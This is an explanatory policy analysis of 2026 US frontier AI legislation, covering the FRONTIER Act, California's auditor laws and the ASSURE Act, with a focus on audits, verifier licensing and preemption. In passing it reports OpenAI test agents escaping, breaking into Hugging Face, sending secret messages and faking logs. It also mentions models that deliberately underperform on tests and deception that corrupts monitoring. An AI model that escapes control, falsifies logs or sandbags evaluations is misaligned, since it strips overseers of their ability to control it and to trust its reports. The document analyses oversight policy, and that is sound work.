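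The July bill won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes frontier AI auditing, had been concerned about the draft. But in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far, citing its narrower preemption and its auditing rules.

| | Executive order | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Voluntary government tests of cyber capabilities | One combined audit and assessment by an IVO, twice a year | Yearly compliance audit, plus an IVO assessment at least every six months for very large developers |
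| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None |
| State laws | Unaffected | Three-year ban on regulating model development | Permanent ban on rules about transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |

### Two levels of duty

As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) distinguishes large frontier developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, from very large ones, which have spent at least $10 billion. Both groups must also pass a revenue test.

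A **large developer** would have to publish a frontier AI framework within a year of enactment and comply with it. Unlike in California and Illinois, the framework would have to meet minimum requirements, which a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write within 180 days and review every year. Depending on those requirements, a promise as vague as "We test for bioweapons assistance before release" might be unlawful even if the developer kept it.

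The framework must also explain how the developer carries out "utilizing a third party" to assess its risks and safeguards. Unlike California's wording, this seems to assume that the developer uses third parties, so a company that used none would have trouble complying.

The bill's yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois clause, with the same rules on financial ties and nearly the same required contents for the report. The federal auditor would also have access to personnel and systems, which the Illinois clause does not list. But the federal audit would cover only compliance with the framework, while the Illinois audit also covers transparency reports and public statements about catastrophic risk.

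It is unclear how much of the audit report the government would see. One clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, but another gives the Under Secretary access to the audit report on request only in redacted form.

A **very large developer** would have all these duties and would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess it continuously. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only the company's own staff use. It could ask for unredacted records, interviews and access to systems, and would have to describe in its report any important restriction the company placed on that access.

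The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, which gives the company less opportunity to soften a finding before the government reads it. The Under Secretary and the U.S. attorney general could see the full version on request. The company would publish a redacted version within 30 days, and officials who thought the redactions were excessive could ask the Under Secretary to review them, an option Illinois does not offer.

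The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the three state laws do. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model would both count even if nobody was hurt, and developers would have 72 hours to report them. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the escape of its agents whether or not they had deceived the company. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, mentioned that escape when the sponsors introduced the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors had already dropped the injury requirement in the June draft, before the incident became public.

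### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act's standard for an adequacy assessment is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk.

The bill gives no formula, but the natural way to combine probability and size is to multiply them. Suppose an IVO puts a model's expected benefits at $100 billion and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contributes to a disaster costing $10 trillion:

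expected loss = 1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The benefits are ten times the expected loss, so the model passes. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 50, the expected loss would be $200 billion and the model would fail. The verdict changes at 1 in 100. Assessors have no record of past AI catastrophes to help them distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 50, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

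The standard also requires only that total benefits exceed total risk. If a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster in the example, it would reduce expected losses by $5 billion, but the model would pass without it. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would probably have required such a safeguard.

The comparison is also uneven because it counts all of a model's anticipated benefits, from new medicines to faster paperwork, but only catastrophic risks. A model's contribution to fraud or to thousands of separate injuries would not count. The bill does not say whether an assessor should credit a model with all its benefits or use the far stricter test of crediting only those that existing, safer models could not provide.

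Still, the approach has advantages. No useful model is free of risk, and a rule that ignored benefits could block a model that would save many more lives than it endangered. The test would also prevent a company from passing simply by keeping its own weak promises. The Under Secretary could remedy some of the vagueness, because the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments, which could specify how to estimate probabilities or which benefits to count.

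### Licensing the verifiers

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would describe the applicant's tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer took it, how it would keep up with the technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

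The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan, or relied on methods that had become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified did not meet the benefit-versus-risk standard, even if no disaster had occurred.

An IVO would have a defence if it could show that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended a fix that would have worked, and that the failure occurred because the developer ignored the recommendation. Suppose an IVO reports that a company's bioweapons test is too easy and specifies a harder one. The company does nothing, and researchers later find that the model gives real help with a pathogen. The IVO would keep its licence. It would lose its licence if it had recommended an only slightly harder test that also missed the danger, and the company had adopted it.

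This rule counteracts one of the main weaknesses of letting companies choose and pay their own assessors. A lenient IVO might attract more clients, but one bad verdict could end its business. The rule might also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable problem to protect themselves, but the defence limits this tactic because a vague warning without an adequate remedy would not prevent revocation. A harder problem could arise if only two or three IVOs existed, since revoking one licence might leave several developers without an assessor. An official would then have good reason to hesitate before revoking it.

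Victims of a catastrophe would have little recourse against a careless IVO. As long as it held a licence when it assessed the model, nobody could sue it for property damage. People who were seriously injured, or the representatives of those injured or killed, could sue only over wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity may be necessary to get anyone to do the work, since one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt a small organisation. But with it, an IVO's main incentive to be careful would be keeping its licence.

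Fathom, a group that supports the bill, hopes for a competitive market of independent verifiers. The Government Accountability Office, which is Congress's own auditor, would report to Congress each year on that market, covering the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

The bill avoids the complaint that trade groups made in Illinois about mandatory audits by "non-existent auditors". Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for new clients. But the bill sets no deadline for granting that first licence, so an administration that disliked the requirement could postpone it indefinitely by not licensing any IVOs.

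### Corrective action and emergency orders

If an IVO recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The company must send the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information undermines an earlier verdict, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report, which starts a faster version of the same process. After a serious incident, the Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment.

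No clause plainly requires the company to adopt the recommendations. The bill penalises companies for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its reports, but not for rejecting its advice. The Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory, so they could create such a requirement. However, the penalty clause does not mention breaches of those regulations. A company might therefore be able to answer every report on time, receive repeated, highly critical opinions and keep selling the model, though it would suffer bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits.

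The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could also act without waiting for an IVO. The power would cover every frontier developer, whatever its size.

The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger left no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing within the first 10 days and would be entitled to a decision within 30 days of asking. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it as long as new findings supported it. Orders would normally extend to fine-tuned copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid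 an order by making small changes to the model.

A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Unless a final order followed, a provisional order could be challenged only on constitutional grounds, so the Secretary could shut down a model for six weeks and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court on any other grounds. But the bill would also protect developers from improvised bans by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

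### Fines and the role of state attorneys general

A developer could be fined up to $1 million for each violation of most of the rules on transparency, audits and assessments. California has the same maximum, but the federal bill would count each day as a new violation, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

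State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, IVO reports and referrals. They could also sue for the same fines and seek court orders, unless the federal attorney general was already suing over the same violations. This would keep some enforcement going if federal officials lost interest. However, states would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, and the bill has no provision for what happens if the Under Secretary writes none.

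### Should Washington or the states make the rules?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and assessments of that risk, or incident reporting. This would apparently displace the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state might argue that duties it had already enacted were not "new", but the bill stops states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws.

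Supporters of **a single federal standard** point out that a frontier model is the same product in every state. A company can't easily train one model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest state may set the rule for the whole country. Houchin warned in June that a patchwork of 50 state laws would help China catch up (quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* described the draft as setting one baseline for developing frontier models while leaving states most of their authority over how people use AI. National security is also mainly a federal responsibility, as OpenAI argued when it opposed SB 1047.

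The case for a single federal standard is stronger when that standard is demanding. No state has an adequacy assessment or emergency power like those in the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed the bill and officials carried it out vigorously, a stronger law would replace three fairly weak ones.

For now, the patchwork of state laws is less of a burden than its critics suggest. The three states' laws differ mainly in their deadlines, fines and the Illinois audit, and the Illinois clause on equivalent federal rules shows a way to avoid duplication without preemption. The burden would grow if California adopted the ASSURE Act and other states wrote their own versions.

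Defenders of state authority can point out that the states acted while Congress was still debating, and that states can correct their mistakes sooner. California's ASSURE Act, for example, came within months of the Hugging Face incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could make such corrections in the areas the act covers, and the ban on state rules has no end date. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But its argument that no president or agency can erase state laws is an objection to executive action, and Congress can displace state law by statute.

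Timing strengthens the states' case. The ban has no separate start date, so it would presumably begin on enactment, while federal frameworks and audits would not be due until a year later. IVO assessments would come later still, and only if the Under Secretary licensed an IVO. In the meantime, a developer might have no enforceable framework. The ban also protects developers of every size, including those too small for the federal framework and audit duties, so states could not impose similar duties on them. Congress could fix both problems by letting state laws stand until the federal duties began and by limiting the ban to companies that have those duties.

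In other ways, the bill would leave states more room than the June draft would have. The draft would have suspended a California law on disclosing summaries of training data, according to Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act would probably spare it, because the ban covers information about training only when it relates to catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue because it cites general laws.

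Read literally, the ban would stop a state from making developers publish their safety plans but would let it prohibit the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's legislators once tried to do, because such a prohibition is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A court might have to decide whether that reading is right. Developers would argue that Congress seems to have wanted states to stay out of how companies train and release models, since the clause preserving state power over the use of AI excludes obligations of that kind.

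### Where the measures stood in December 2026

The executive order took effect when Trump signed it and lasts until a president revokes it. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for the order's framework, which is voluntary for developers.

The Great American AI Act was a draft for comment, and its sponsors have pursued parts of it separately. In June the House science committee advanced an Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law, which the draft had also proposed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted the full draft could get out of committee.

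The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December. House leaders referred it to the energy and commerce committee and the science committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the referral as the latest action in early September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models during tests, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote, since none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

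Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' gains in the November midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

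## Who is fit to audit, and what outside reviews have shown

Illinois will require audits from 2028, but its legislators wrote no standards for them and were vague about what makes an auditor competent. California's legislators have started with the auditors instead. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate expert auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements".

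### SB 813 and the legal shield it lost

The final text of *SB 813*, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their technical staff, their conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that account for misrepresentation, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an auditor that holds a developer's unredacted test results is an attractive target for hackers. The text sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

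State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813. Fathom, which also supports the FRONTIER Act, was the bill's source (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework that carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's AI panel.

The 2025 version gave developers a much stronger reason to volunteer. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else. Suppose a certified model helped an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, and an injured patient sued the developer. Read literally,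 the bill would have let the developer win even if the patient could show that the developer had ignored warnings.

Legislators first weakened this defence to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the patient could have overcome with evidence of those warnings. By January 2026 they had dropped the presumption too. In the final law, a developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a court can decide how much weight to give it.

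The shield was meant to encourage audits, since few companies will pay for a demanding audit that can only embarrass them. Brundage and colleagues think such protection is most defensible when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions would not have stopped. They warn that giving developers a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone else worse off. In 2025 California had no designated auditors and no standard for judging them, so it would have been promising developers protection in return for certificates of unknown quality. The legislators were right to remove the shield, but developers now have little to gain from a voluntary audit unless their customers or insurers start asking for one.

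A 2026 version of SB 813 that the California Assembly analysed would also have created a state commission to publish standards for the audits themselves: a minimum standard for compliance with California law, and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. The final law has no commission. The agency will consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but its main task is to decide who is a good auditor, and the auditors will still use their own methods.

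### AB 1405's register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. Checking whether a company follows its own frontier AI framework, as SB 53 requires, would count. A laboratory that only tests a model's answers about pathogens probably would not have to register, because it examines the model and not the company's controls.

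Registration is much easier to get than a licence. An auditor must submit its business details, any certifications, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies. It must also give the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. Auditors don't take an examination, and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

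The rules on independence are more demanding:

- An auditor may not take a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit a system or process that it materially helped to design or run for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
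- The individuals doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor could seek a job at the company days after signing a favourable report. Licensed accountants automatically meet the independence rules if they follow their profession's code, and California's accountancy board, rather than the agency, would investigate complaints against them.

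The auditor's report must state whether the company followed its internal safety protocols within the audit's scope. It must also disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access. Readers could then tell whether an auditor who reported no problems had seen all the evidence or very little of it. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

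Virginia is at an earlier stage. According to the Transparency Coalition, HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how Virginia could license AI auditors and to recommend legislation. The coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. This is apparently the study that the trade association CCIA urged Illinois to copy before requiring audits.

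### What reviewers have been able to see

A few outside organisations already examine frontier models. The best known are METR, Apollo Research (which focuses on whether models deceive people), and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States. Brundage and colleagues surveyed this work up to December 2025 and gave an unflattering account of the field. Several of them work for METR or Apollo, so they know the record first-hand but also have an interest in more auditing.

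One of the most thorough reviews concerned Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined Anthropic's methods, evaluation results, descriptions of safeguards and information about how it had deployed the models. METR also based an analysis partly on an unredacted safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Illinois officials, who will normally receive audit reports with the company's redactions, could benefit from the same kind of check. The review's weakness was that METR depended largely on evidence Anthropic had produced. If Anthropic had overlooked a kind of sabotage in its tests, METR could have pointed out the omission but would have had no results to examine.

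OpenAI invited outsiders to comment on its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. They read unpublished drafts, focusing on experiments in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous, and sent back criticisms and recommendations. This focus was sensible because OpenAI cannot recall the weights if a user does the same thing. But outside comments on a company's experiment provide weaker evidence than repeating the experiment would.

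In its review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also estimated how capable OpenAI's later models might become, which could keep its conclusions useful for longer than a verdict on that model alone. The estimate relied partly on private statements from OpenAI about its expectations and plans, which METR had to take largely on trust.

The most revealing review was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They found that the agents had sent secret messages and faked logs. But they saw only 18 days of activity and had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or response, so they could say very little about whether the company had been careless.

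The government institutes have had some of the deepest access before release, including to internal documents and to models' chains of thought. The British institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers, though still only part of what it learns. Yet the deepest access known to Brundage and colleagues in any of these pilots was modest. It consisted of:

- testing through an API, the kind of software connection that customers use;
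- some unpublished documents;
- the chain of thought;
- versions of a model that do not refuse requests;
- private assurances from the company;
- one interview with a member of staff.

Most evaluators get less than this. They rarely have more than a few weeks, and often only days. They also face practical problems, such as tight limits on how many questions they can ask, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and companies that switch to a weaker version of the model at busy times without telling them. Updating the model during testing can make earlier results worthless. Companies often won't promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, and such training could make the next model look safer than it is.

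Testing can show that a model is dangerous more conclusively than it can show that the model is safe. Testers who obtain working instructions for a weapon have shown that the model can provide them, but if they fail, a more skilled or patient attacker might still succeed.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers who learn that a company "passed an audit" also need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to provide that information. The costs are their own rough estimates.

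| Level | Time | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | The auditor's own tests through an API, selected documents, a few interviews, the company's written statements | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
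| 3. High | Several years | Full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

How an auditor would check the promise "We test for bioweapons assistance before release" depends on the level of the audit. At level 1, the auditor would put its own questions about pathogens to the model and read the company's account of its test. At level 2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that staff had followed the release procedure, and confirm that the model on sale was the one they had tested. At level 3, the auditor could also look for an undisclosed large model by comparing the work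 the company's chips had done with the training runs it had declared. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company is trying to cheat, as inspectors do under an arms control treaty.

In January 2026 the paper recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It forecast that level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and the higher levels possibly during 2027 if investment began soon. At $1 million, a level 2 audit would cost 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois covers. A company that size can afford the fee, although it excludes the time of the company's own staff.

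The higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which readers apply an auditor's correct verdict on one part of a company to the whole. An auditor might examine the flagship product while staff use a riskier model internally. A company might change a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A company can also protect its public service well but its model weights poorly.

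OpenAI's runaway agents illustrate the first of these errors. Even a perfect audit of the public version of ChatGPT would not have revealed the danger from an unreleased model in an internal test.

Illinois did not specify a level of assurance. Its auditors' access to unredacted documents resembles level 2, but an auditor who could not negotiate interviews or access to a model would depend on the company's paperwork almost as much as at level 1. Requiring every audit report to state its level on the first page would be a simple improvement.

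### Enron, Boeing and who pays

Illinois and California let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as listed companies do with their financial auditors. The Transparency Coalition thinks reputation can keep such auditors honest, and points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed because it had approved the books of Enron, an energy company that committed a huge fraud. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving those books, and Enron's investors lost their money.

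Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A severe audit could have put the consulting fees, more than half of the total, at risk. Andersen was also auditing work it had helped to design. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work, but it does not expressly ban unrelated consulting for the same client. Such consulting would be unlawful only if it could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity.

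After Enron, Congress restricted consulting by auditors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect them. Its inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking in their work. The public also expects financial auditors to catch every fraud, but their task is to give reasonable assurance that the accounts are right. People could easily expect too much of an AI audit as well, especially one at level 1.

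Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be difficult to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. The European code's drafters expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies. If every client paid the same fee, an auditor would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its income, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would therefore need a large share of the market, and if it audited most of them, its mistakes would affect most of the industry. Accounting and security firms with other business could stay under the limit more easily than specialists like METR.

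Insurers could pay for audits instead of the company, since they lose money when an auditor underestimates a risk. A regulator could also assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that they would gain nothing by being lenient. Brundage and colleagues favour research on these arrangements but do not choose one, because there is little evidence about how well they work. They wanted progress by the end of 2026. SB 813 expressly allows an IVO to accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, provided that the fee does not depend on the result.

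Changing who pays AI evaluators would not remove all the pressure on them, because they also depend on the developer for access to its next model, and a developer that disliked a report could invite someone else. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies, often from a previous job, and those shares are hard to sell quickly while the companies remain private. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they are auditing, but letting specialists who hold such shares work under them if they disclose it.

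Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total, shows what can happen when a company's own employees check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Some Boeing staff were supposed to represent the regulator, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

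This was a failure of self-certification, so it supports outside audits more than it undermines them. It is also a reason to be cautious about placing evaluators inside companies, as California's ASSURE Act proposes. Such evaluators need an employer other than the developer and a safe way to report pressure.

### Are there enough auditors, and do they have methods?

The trade groups that opposed the Illinois audits were right that auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI has substantially less.

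A rough calculation shows what a mandate would demand. Suppose 15 developers each need a team of six for half a year:

15 × 6 × 0.5 = 45 person-years of work every year

METR and Apollo together have between 36 and 70 employees, many of whom do research. They could not take on all 45 person-years of this work without giving up most of what they do now. But it is a small amount for the large accounting firms, which already know how to check records and test internal controls. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably provide the lower levels of assurance widely by drawing on academics and other professionals, but could not immediately provide the highest levels everywhere.

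The risk of lawsuits could keep some of these people from auditing. A developer might sue over a report that lowered its share price, and victims of a disaster might sue an auditor that has far less money than the developer. Auditors might then refuse the riskiest clients, which most need auditing. The paper suggests limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims can still recover damages from someone. SB 813, unlike the FRONTIER Act, gives auditors no immunity.

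The shortage of methods is harder to fix. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. It does not set a limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators use different scenarios and scoring rules, often without stating what would count as failure. Some models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, and an auditor who misses this would underestimate what the model can do.

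The NYU centre replied to the trade groups that a mandate will draw in both people and methods, and some history supports this. Modern financial auditing developed in the nineteenth century, when foreign investors were financing American railways and wanted someone to check the accounts. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, built its business partly because customers avoided untested goods. Both professions developed before a complete set of standards existed.

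These examples also show how slowly good standards can develop. The strict rules on auditors' independence came after Enron, more than a century after the railway boom. American drug makers needed no approval to sell a medicine until after one product killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues favour mandatory audits in some form, but accept that too much demand too soon could lead auditors to churn out poor work.

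Mandating audits would do more to relieve the shortage of auditors than the shortage of methods. Guaranteed fees will attract accountants, security testers and biologists. But those fees may not pay for the slower research needed to detect a model that hides its abilities, because the client is buying a report and a better test may only make the findings less favorable. The shortage of methods matters much more for adequacy assessments than for compliance audits, and governments or foundations would probably have to fund much of the research.

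Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, the day California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before California's register opens. The first Illinois auditors may therefore have to choose their methods before either is ready. If California publishes its criteria early, auditors could treat them as evidence of the "best practices" that Illinois requires auditors to follow.

Legislators could test fairly cheaply how reliable audit methods are. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If two competent teams examined the same developer and disagreed about whether its safeguards were adequate, a state would have good reason to delay penalties based on such judgements. It could still require audits and publish the disagreements, so researchers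 could see where the methods most need work.

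## California's ASSURE Act: evaluators stationed inside companies

California's 2026 audit laws dealt with who may audit AI companies but did not require any company to hire an auditor. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The bill would have the state assign evaluators to the largest developers. It would also toughen SB 53 by requiring risk assessments before a company uses a new model internally, requiring much faster incident reports, and giving the state emergency powers to stop a model's training.

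On the same day, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would let the state limit the computing power that developers devote to research. Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsor both bills, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). In California, a sponsor is an outside backer who often helps write a bill. Encode and the Secure AI Project, both advocacy groups, also sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. Bonta's backing is less routine, since attorneys general sponsor only a handful of bills a year, according to Mowshowitz. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1.

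### The state report behind the bills

On 18 September, nine days after signing the audit laws, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to implement them faster. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) gives 1 May 2027 as the due date for the criteria for independent verification organizations, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. The order also gave agencies until 16 November to recommend rules on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting.

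The Newsom administration's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* appeared that month and is probably the result. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and SB 27 carry out its recommendations and in some places go further. AB 1 has a counterpart to every subject that Moses lists from the order, but the list does not include limits on research like those in SB 27.

Legislators had also gathered evidence by questioning AI company executives and outside experts at an October hearing, as Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. Earlier that month, Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

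### How AB 1 would change SB 53

In arguing for the bill, Bauer-Kahan says the public learned about the summer's loss-of-control incidents mainly because companies chose to disclose them. Her office sets out the main changes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | The framework must cover internal risks | The developer must assess the model for catastrophic risk |
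| Before release | The developer publishes a transparency report | The developer must also have assessed the model |
| Outside evaluators | Optional | Assigned by the state to large developers |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| State power over a model | None | Emergency orders |

AB 1 would require a company to assess a new model's risks before using it internally, whereas SB 53 lets the company use the model first and report on the risks later. The order matters because a model can do harm long before customers see it. Newsweek reports that developers would also have to address severe threats. That is a much heavier duty than assessment alone, which would let a company record that a model was dangerous and keep using it.

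One of those threats is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. Mowshowitz says AB 1 would treat this as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage, whereas self-improvement is a way of doing research that might lead to those harms. Self-improvement will need a careful definition, because companies already use AI to develop AI, and a loose one could cover ordinary programming help.

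An assessment before internal use might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Assessing a model requires running it, so the assessment itself can go wrong. AB 1's other provisions address that problem more directly.

The bill would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents, so a company would have to report an escape even if nobody was hurt. A report written within 24 hours will often be incomplete or wrong, but the state could start asking questions while the evidence was fresh. The deadline would help less when a company does not know what its agents have done. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. If the 24 hours start at discovery, as under SB 53, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until it made that connection.

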